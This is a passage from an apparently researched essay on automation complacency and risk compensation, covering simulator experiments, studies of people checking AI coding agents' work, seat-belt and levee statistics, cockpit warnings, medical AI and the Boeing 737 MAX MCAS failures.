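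Participants did two tasks by hand. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the computer detected and corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the odd reading and press the right key.

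For some participants, the computer's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

In the 24-person experiment, the groups differed significantly in every ten-minute block except the first. People with variable automation were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed. People with constant automation kept missing most of the faults that the others caught. They improved only when the researchers switched off the automation for the last 20 minutes, and even then they did not catch up with the other group.

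The 1993 paper also tested people whose only task was watching the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and the computer's reliability made no difference. This seems to me the most important result in the early research, because it means that having a computer watch for failures made people careless only when they also had other tasks.

Among people whose automation had constant reliability, those whose computer caught 56% of faults showed no statistically significant advantage over those whose computer caught 87.5%. This was true even though the first group had to deal with seven failures every ten minutes and had plenty of evidence that the computer was poor. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the consistency of automation does more than its quality to make people less watchful. But the 24 participants were split into so many groups that each had very few people, so the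 experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

One simple explanation for poor monitoring was that the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (1997) by moving the gauges to the centre. According to Prinzel, people still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% and well when it varied.

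Automation also helped people in these studies. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, the computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, with periods of manual control in between. Participants tracked the target better when the computer handled one of the other tasks, and they responded to faulty gauges faster when it handled the target or the fuel. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took a task back. The gains shrank with practice, but such gains are the reason to automate, so any harm from complacency has to be weighed against them.

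### Whether experience and training help

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and confirmed that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not get rid of it.

The review also covers automation bias, a tendency to go along with an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. Someone may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Like complacency, automation bias affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes complacency, which shows when expected advice goes missing, from automation bias, which shows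 when the advice is wrong.

So a company can't solve the problem by appointing experienced supervisors and telling them to be careful. Exposing supervisors to failures looks more promising, since the people who stayed alert in the simulator were those whose automation regularly got worse. But Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. The effect of exposure may also be brief, since Prinzel summarises research in which trust fell after a malfunction and then recovered as long as nothing else went wrong.

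In Prinzel's experiment, people with more confidence in their own monitoring were less prone to complacency, but they were also less flexible in using the automation to manage their workload.

### People overseeing AI agents

AI agents put many more people in the position of Bainbridge's operators. An agent that writes software may ask its user to approve commands, and it produces plans, code and explanations faster than anybody can read them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this arrangement weakens the human abilities it depends on. Users who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

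Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach the next model that bad work is acceptable. Their position paper draws on other people's research, including self-reports by frustrated programmers. They make a good case that the older findings should apply to agents, but they do not measure how much less people check the agents' work.

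Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Looks Fine to Me*. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked less when the stakes were low or the AI had been doing well. One recalled suddenly paying attention again after finding that an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault that made automated checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

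Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, the participant rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers also traced what each participant did before handing over the code, and so could see where the checking broke down.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
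|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In six of the 43 cases, the person saw that the safeguard had passed the work and looked no further. Far more often, people checked in a way that could not have found the problem. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

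Both knowledge and effort mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for people who missed one.

Halfway through this experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got the feedback, so there was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

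An obvious failure may have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. If this result holds up, a single success was enough to cancel the effect of the failure. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and participants fixed about 40% of silent defects overall, whether the defects came before or after the obvious failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

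A larger limitation is that nobody in the study worked without an agent, or with a more reliable one, so it can't show how much the agent or the automated checks reduced people's own checking. The agent was also wrong in four of the six tasks, on small problems with planted faults. People who use a good agent every day see far fewer failures, which might make them less watchful than these participants, though they would also have fewer defects to miss.

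### Automation and the appetite for risk

A safeguard could also change how much risk people take while they are still paying attention. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested this on university students with a standard game in which each pump of a simulated balloon earns a little money and a burst balloon earns nothing.

In the first experiment, 55 students pumped some balloons by hand and let a computer pump others until they told it to stop. They took less risk with the computer. On balloons that did not burst, they stopped after an average of 14.8 pumps with the computer and 17.0 by hand. A second experiment, with 43 students, varied how much control they had over starting the inflation. Students stopped after 20.5 pumps when the computer controlled the start entirely, and after 21.7 when they chose the moment and pressed a key that the computer had specified.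 They also reported a weaker sense of agency, or feeling of control, when the computer controlled the start, and Chen and Zhang's analysis suggests that this explains the extra caution.

The third experiment bears more directly on safeguards. A warning flashed when the balloon reached roughly half its capacity, but only on 20%, 50% or 80% of balloons, and the 51 students knew which rate applied. They pumped more when the warning was more dependable, with 32.5 pumps at the 20% rate, 34.6 at 50% and 37.4 at 80%. At first sight this is risk compensation, since the most dependable warning led people to pump about 15% more than the least dependable one.

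However, the number of burst balloons did not change significantly. A student who saw the warning knew that the balloon could take nearly as many pumps again, so using the warning to pump further was often sensible. The three experiments suggest that automation has no single effect on risk-taking, since handing over control made students slightly more cautious and better warnings made them bolder.

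### Is it complacency or good sense?

Some researchers, including Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000, have argued that psychologists should stop talking about complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator for failing to detect a signal. A person with several jobs can't look at everything at once, and it makes sense to look less often at whatever rarely goes wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. In the flight simulator, for example, a fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss about half. To call that person complacent, a researcher has to show that they should have looked more often.

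The coding experiment shows how much the earlier test, which compares *pL* with *c*, depends on the failure rate. One task in three had a silent defect, and people who fixed one spent about five minutes longer on the task. If five extra minutes were always enough to find and fix a defect, checking every task would save time whenever a missed defect added more than 15 minutes of work later. If only one task in 100 had a silent defect, checking would save time only when a missed defect added more than about eight hours. Participants had little to lose by missing a defect, and one told the researchers that the tasks had seemed too unimportant for much effort.

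The early simulator studies are open to the same objection. The researchers told participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on the two manual tasks. If a participant missed a fault, it corrected itself after ten seconds. Some participants may have ignored the gauges because they reasonably took that to be what the researchers wanted.

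But good sense doesn't explain the whole pattern. The variable automation was as reliable on average as the two kinds of constant automation, yet the people supervising it caught many more failures. And if people were matching their effort to the failure rate, those with the 56% computer should have watched much more closely than those with the 87.5% computer, but the small experiment found no sign that they did. Variable automation may still deserve more attention, because its user has to keep checking how reliable it currently is.

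*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* is an attempt to supply the missing standard. The model assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation and finds the one with the lowest cost. Its developers applied it to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a more costly way, at least at first, which supports the charge of complacency. But the model also implies that people should look equally often however reliable the automation is, which conflicts with the simple cost test above. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends partly on the costs the modeller chooses.

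Another objection is that the word "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that their field relies on concepts that sound scientific but merely rename a familiar problem. An investigator who infers complacency from a missed warning, and then blames the missed warning on complacency, reasons in a circle, much like a critic who defines overreliance by the harm it causes. *The danger of losing situation awareness*, a later comment in the same journal, made this charge against Parasuraman and Manzey's model. The dispute has practical consequences because investigators and courts have used complacency to blame human drivers for accidents involving automated cars.

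Defenders of this kind of research reply that they can define such concepts by what people do and measure them in experiments. For complacency, that means measuring people's checking separately from its result. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded both which tests people ran and which defects they missed. In 14 of the 43 cases where a defect survived, the participant had tested for risks relevant to the task. An investigator who saw only the outcome might have attributed all 43 to complacency.

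I think critics of the concept of complacency are right about accident reports but mostly wrong about the better experiments. "The operator was complacent" is a poor explanation when nobody knows how often the operator checked or how often checking was worthwhile. Researchers can find out both, and the simulator studies give fairly good reason to think that busy people check steady automation too little.

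### From one operator to an organisation

All of these experiments tested individuals, for a few hours at most, but an organisation can be complacent even when its staff are careful. A company's engineers might read every command an agent issues while its managers halve the monitoring team because a year passed without incident. Conversely, engineers might approve almost everything without reading it, while their company, knowing this, audits a random sample of approved actions and plants occasional faults to see who notices.

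Experimenters also set conditions that an employer would normally choose. Parasuraman and colleagues decided how many tasks each participant had, and those who only had to watch the gauges did well. An employer who has someone supervise an agent on top of a full day's other work has chosen the conditions in which people do badly. A company could make that staffing decision even if it understood the risk accurately.

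Mitchell and colleagues therefore address their recommendations to organisations. They want companies that use agents to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and maintain the supervisors' skills in the work itself, and they want developers to build in pauses at important decisions. These proposals are reasonable, but *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives a reason to test them first. It applies Bainbridge's idea to the human factors profession, arguing that the profession's usual remedies, including training and procedures, can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

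A direct test would have to follow organisations for years. Researchers could record the share of an agent's approved actions that people later re-examine, and use independent audits to estimate how often those actions are wrong. If that share fell during a long period without incidents, while errors remained as frequent and as harmful, that would be evidence that the organisation had become complacent. If the error rate fell too, the organisation might simply be putting its effort where it was needed.

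## Outcome statistics before and after safeguards were introduced

Counts of deaths, injuries and losses before and after a safeguard was introduced come much closer to measuring its net effect than simulator studies, in which nobody gets hurt. Some of these counts can also be used to test whether people take more risk, but other things change at the same time. If road deaths fall by 8% in the year a seat-belt law takes effect, the law may be the cause, or petrol may have become expensive and people may have driven less. Statisticians call the petrol price a confounder, and much of the dispute about risk compensation is about confounders.

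### Seat belts

Sam Peltzman's theory predicts that better-protected drivers will speed up. He tested it on American road deaths from 1947 to 1972. In the mid-1960s regulators began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that deaths would be 20% higher without them. Peltzman modelled deaths in the years before regulation, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the share of young drivers. He then projected the model forward to estimate deaths without the devices, and compared the estimate with actual deaths. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant could find no benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

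An estimate like this depends on the accuracy of the projection. When critics separated motorcycles from cars and dropped some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the same approach suggested that regulation had saved lives. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

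Seat-belt laws give better evidence, because governments passed them on known dates and American states passed them in different years. Vrolix (2006) reviewed dozens of these studies in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They were cautious about blaming the law for the increases. Evans and Graham estimated that American laws cut deaths inside cars by about 8%. They also found about 9% more pedestrian deaths and 14% more cyclist deaths in states with weakly enforced laws.

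Even if the laws caused all of those increases, they would still have saved many lives overall, because most people who die on American roads are inside a vehicle. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. At those numbers, an 8% fall in occupant deaths means 2,800 fewer deaths a year, and a 14% rise in other deaths means 700 more. Other deaths would have to rise by 56% to cancel the benefit, which is far more than any of these estimates.

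The increases may not be real either. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, pointed out that people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so high belt use and high death rates can occur together even if belts make nobody reckless. They therefore looked only at changes in belt use that followed from new laws, using data from every state between 1983 and 1997. With this method, the link between belt use and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists was no longer statistically significant.

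Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government estimated 5,536. One possible explanation for the gap is that cautious people are the most likely to obey a new belt law, and they crash less. Risk compensation is another, but it should also have increased deaths outside the car.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5–9%. Before these laws took effect, death rates followed similar trends in states with and without them, which makes a confounder less likely. Laws that require police to have another reason to stop the car had smaller and less certain effects.

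In most of Anderson and colleagues' analyses, the laws had no detectable effect on people outside the car. But when they gave more weight to populous states, upgrading from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four analyses. The data are therefore consistent with a modest amount of compensation, but very hard to reconcile with Peltzman's conclusion that drivers cancelled the whole benefit.

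### When drivers do compensate

Antilock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. Drivers change their behavior in response to them much more clearly than they do with seat belts. Vrolix describes a study in Oslo in which taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. In Munich, a taxi company ran otherwise identical cars with and without the brakes. The drivers with antilock brakes drove faster and took corners more sharply, and had about as many accidents as the others.

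Some of the disappointing statistics on antilock brakes don't reflect reckless driving. An American analysis found that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stop faster than the older cars behind them can. The safeguard moved part of the risk to a different type of crash. On dry roads, the same analysis found that cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front, which looks more like the result of drivers taking risks.

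The reverse happened in Sweden when it switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. People expected chaos and drove very carefully. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, then returned to their old level within about a year as people got used to the change.

James Hedlund, who surveyed this research in a lecture published in 2000, proposed four conditions that help predict when people will compensate for a safeguard. They have to notice it. It has to affect them, for instance by making them feel safer or making the task easier. They need something to gain from changing their behaviour and the freedom to change it. Antilock brakes meet all four conditions, since a driver feels them working, gets home sooner by driving faster and usually has no police officer watching. An energy-absorbing steering column fails the first condition, because it does nothing a driver can notice until a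 crash.

Other researchers in Vrolix's review similarly concluded that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that make accidents less harmful. Airbags, which are of the second kind, don't clearly fit this rule. When they became standard on 21 car models, injury claims for 16 of the models rose relative to other cars, but a larger follow-up found an increase in only two of the four periods it covered.

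A monitor on an AI agent could easily meet Hedlund's conditions. Engineers know it is there and feel safer because of it, the company earns more by giving the agent more work, and often nobody outside the company limits how much work it gives. Developers who build on a model have less reason to respond to a small training change that makes the model refuse slightly more often, because that change is harder to notice.

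### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) found 23 studies that tested some version of a common argument against helmet laws, that cyclists in helmets ride more dangerously. Eighteen did not support it, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it.

That tally overstates how much researchers know. Ten of the studies suggested that cyclists with helmets ride more safely than those without, but careful people may be more likely to buy helmets. Only three studies tested the theory directly, by observing the same cyclists first without a helmet and then with one, and none of the three supported it. In one, cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Some writers had counted this as evidence of risk compensation, but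 Esmaeilikia and colleagues object that slowing down when protection is removed does not show that people speed up when they gain it.

In one of the two supporting studies, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker asked adults to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The participants thought the headgear was only there to hold the tracker. Those wearing the helmet took more risk in a computer game that involved inflating a balloon, where a helmet offers no protection. If the effect is real, it isn't the rational trade-off that Peltzman had in mind, and it would be hard to predict from the protection a safeguard gives.

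A fall in injuries after a helmet law can also make helmets look more effective than they are. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that some people may give up cycling when helmets become compulsory, though not necessarily for long. Fewer cyclists would mean fewer head injuries even if helmets did nothing, so a fair comparison has to count injuries per cyclist or per mile. The review nonetheless concludes that the fall in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in how people ride.

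### Building behind levees

Levees, the embankments that hold rivers back, are the best place to look for large risk compensation, and researchers have found some there. A town behind a levee can keep increasing its exposure for decades by growing, while a driver can increase exposure only so far because there are limits to how fast anyone can drive to work.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022) estimated in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees raised the rate of house-building by more than 50% compared with areas that had no levee. The effect faded over time but lasted for decades. In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined a national database of American levees with decades of land-cover maps. They found that urban growth on the land behind a levee sped up by 62% after it was built.

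The 62% overstates the levees' effect, because growth in the surrounding counties also sped up, by 29%. Relative to the county, development on the protected land grew about a quarter faster than before. Even this comparison is imperfect, since officials may build levees where they already expect a town to expand. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, an article about the project, describes how hard it was to separate the levee's effect from everything else that makes a town grow. In some counties, growth slowed after the levee was finished.

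Ding and colleagues' most useful finding for designing safeguards is that the effect weakened over time and has reversed since the late 1970s. They credit laws that restrict building on flood plains. In Hedlund's terms, people still noticed the levee and still stood to gain from building behind it, but they were no longer free to do so.

Households also buy about 20% less flood insurance after a levee is built. Some have presumably stopped worrying about floods, but levees can change the price of insurance and who has to buy it, so complacency may not explain the whole drop.

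*The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) found that levees do cut flood losses in metropolitan areas, by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder. It also found that some measures aimed at behaviour worked well, notably flood warnings and one-to-one advice to residents on protecting their homes.

House prices give another way to measure the net effect, because buyers will pay more for a home that is less likely to flood. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, studied levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. Protected homes gained 2.8% in value on average, or $862 million in total. But levees divert water elsewhere, and nearby homes without protection lost up to 1.1%, or $631 million in total. This loss offset 73% of the gain, and it didn't depend on anybody taking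 more risk. Construction costs exceeded the measured benefits for most of the projects whose costs Bradt and Aldy could find. In 30% of the projects, some of the losses fell on another county, so the local officials who asked for the levee had little reason to count them.

### Warnings in the cockpit

Commercial aviation is probably the clearest case of safeguards that kept most of their benefit. For decades, one of the main causes of airline passenger deaths was crews flying sound aircraft into mountains or the sea without realising how low they were. The US Federal Aviation Administration has estimated that large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before ground-proximity warnings existed, and about two a year in the mid-1970s, when it made the warnings compulsory. The early device measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and sounded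 an alarm if that height was shrinking too fast, so it could warn too late if the ground ahead rose steeply. Later versions compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn about a mountain several miles ahead. Such crashes are now rare among large airliners, although airlines fly far more than they did in the 1970s.

Collision-avoidance equipment on each aircraft signals the radio transponders of others nearby and uses the replies to calculate how soon they will come close. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate commands for one crew to climb and the other to descend. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, has estimated that these systems cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five. The estimate relies on models of how aircraft meet and how pilots respond, because real collisions are too rare to measure the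 effect directly. The systems do not issue commands to climb or descend close to the ground, where they could cause a crash, so they issued none when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

These devices were not the only cause of the improvement. Radar, navigation, pilot training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, and no country ran a controlled trial of the warnings. But risk compensation was probably small. Pilots have little to gain from recklessness, and they lack the freedom that Hedlund's last condition requires, because air traffic controllers and company rules would not let them fly closer to a mountain.

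### AI in medicine

Medicine has some of the best outcome data on AI, because hospitals record whether a doctor found the disease. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced software at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the colonoscopy video. The centres then did some examinations with the software and some without. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those in the three months after.

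The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (795 examinations) to 22.4% (648 examinations). This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. All 19 doctors were very experienced. The obvious interpretation, which Bainbridge would have predicted, is that they had begun to rely on the software and searched less effectively without it.

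The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The centres did about 74% more examinations in the later period (1,382, including 734 with AI), and doctors in a hurry may miss more. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. In randomised trials, such software has generally raised detection, yet doctors using it in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. The study is good reason to worry about lost skill, but it needs repeating with a control group of doctors who never receive the software.

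A randomised trial in Sweden avoided most of these problems. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to either the usual reading by two radiologists or a reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

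Radiologists using AI detected cancer at screening in 80.5% of the women who had it, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial is strong evidence on the net effect because the radiologists were free to become complacent. If some of them trusted a low score too readily, the 80.5% already reflects the cancers they missed as a result. The trial measured how well doctors did with AI, while the Polish study measured how well they did after losing it, so the two results do not contradict each other. This kind of trial is also not good at detecting lost skill. If the same radiologists read for both groups, any decline in their own ability would also lower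 the results of the group without AI and make the software look better by comparison.

A hospital can't expect better outcomes from a tool that doesn't work well. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold a program that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In the company's own tests, it had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

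Epic has since revised the program. The episode is evidence of hidden weaknesses more than of complacency, because Wong and colleagues measured the tool's accuracy, not how staff behaved around it. Doctors could have become less watchful because the program was running, or they could have learned to ignore it. Hospitals could not know how weak the program was until somebody compared its alerts with their own patients' outcomes.

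### Rare disasters behind a good average

In 1964 engineers built levees to protect the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. Researchers comparing outcomes before and after the levees were built might have judged them a success if their data had ended in October 1970.

A safeguard can lower average losses and still make the worst disaster worse. Suppose a town on a flood plain has a small flood in 10% of years, costing $10 million, and a large one in 1% of years, costing $50 million. Average losses are $1 million a year from small floods and $0.5 million from large ones, or $1.5 million in total. A levee then stops all the small floods but none of the large ones. Encouraged by this, the town doubles in size, so a large flood now costs $100 million, though average losses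 fall to $1 million a year. If the town more than tripled in size instead, average losses would be higher than they were without the levee.

A researcher who studied this town for 30 years after the levee was built would have about a 74% chance of seeing no flood. In that case, the levee would look perfect whether the town had doubled in size or grown tenfold.

If an AI agent completes 10,000 independent tasks without a disaster, the company using it can be 95% confident only that the true disaster rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If a disaster would cost $10 million, that record is still compatible with an expected loss of up to about $3,000 a task. And the tasks are rarely independent, because every copy of the agent has the same flaws.

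## Accident investigations in aviation and spaceflight

Very rare disasters are hard to study statistically, so accident investigators reconstruct individual failures from flight recorders, internal emails and interviews. They can often trace a weakness to the engineer who first noticed it. Barkett and colleagues base much of their argument about AI companies on two such cases, the Boeing 737 MAX and the space shuttle Challenger.

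### A software fix for the 737 MAX

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. One of the fullest public accounts is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

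In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to update the 737, a 1960s design, because a new aircraft would take too long. The existing engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so engineers mounted the larger new ones further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust tended to lift the nose further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one tight turn that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires in testing, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt the resistance slacken, but the rules require the force to change smoothly.

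Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem well enough, so it turned to software. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS would move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. This was plainly a technical fix, since pilots could fly as they always had and the software would compensate.

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, which hardly ever happens on an airline flight. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS work at lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. Slow flight does not produce high G-forces, so engineers dropped the G-force condition. MCAS now depended on the angle of attack, which it took from a single sensor.

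The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors are small vanes on the outside of the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. If the sensor in use wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

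Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power and could be overridden by pulling back on the stick. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on the tanker was sufficient evidence for the MAX, although the two versions differed in these respects.

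### What pilots and regulators knew

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser.

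On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An FAA official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS from the FAA. It told the committee that employees had repeatedly described the system to the agency, naming it and saying it was new. Its chief executive at the time said the manual was supposed to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft, not every detail of its systems. The committee accepted that the FAA had information about MCAS, but found that different offices had received it in fragments, so nobody at the agency understood the whole system.

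Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. Boeing assumed they would recognise a familiar fault, runaway trim, within about four seconds and cut power to the motor. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot took about that long, but another took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

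The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, identified another gap in Boeing's tests. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that Boeing simulated the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that might cause it. A false sensor reading also makes the control column shake, to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. Crews had to make sense of all this while fighting to keep the nose up.

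Because Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly, it rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". At that rating, MCAS did not need a second sensor. Boeing was therefore counting on pilots as a layer of protection, although most of them did not know MCAS existed.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice the problem. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees approved work on the agency's behalf. One of these employees asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. When another engineer asked in 2016 what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down. Boeing did not tell the FAA about these concerns, and no rule required it to. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing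 that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### Two crashes and a near miss

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The captain reported several of the alerts to maintenance staff but did not mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

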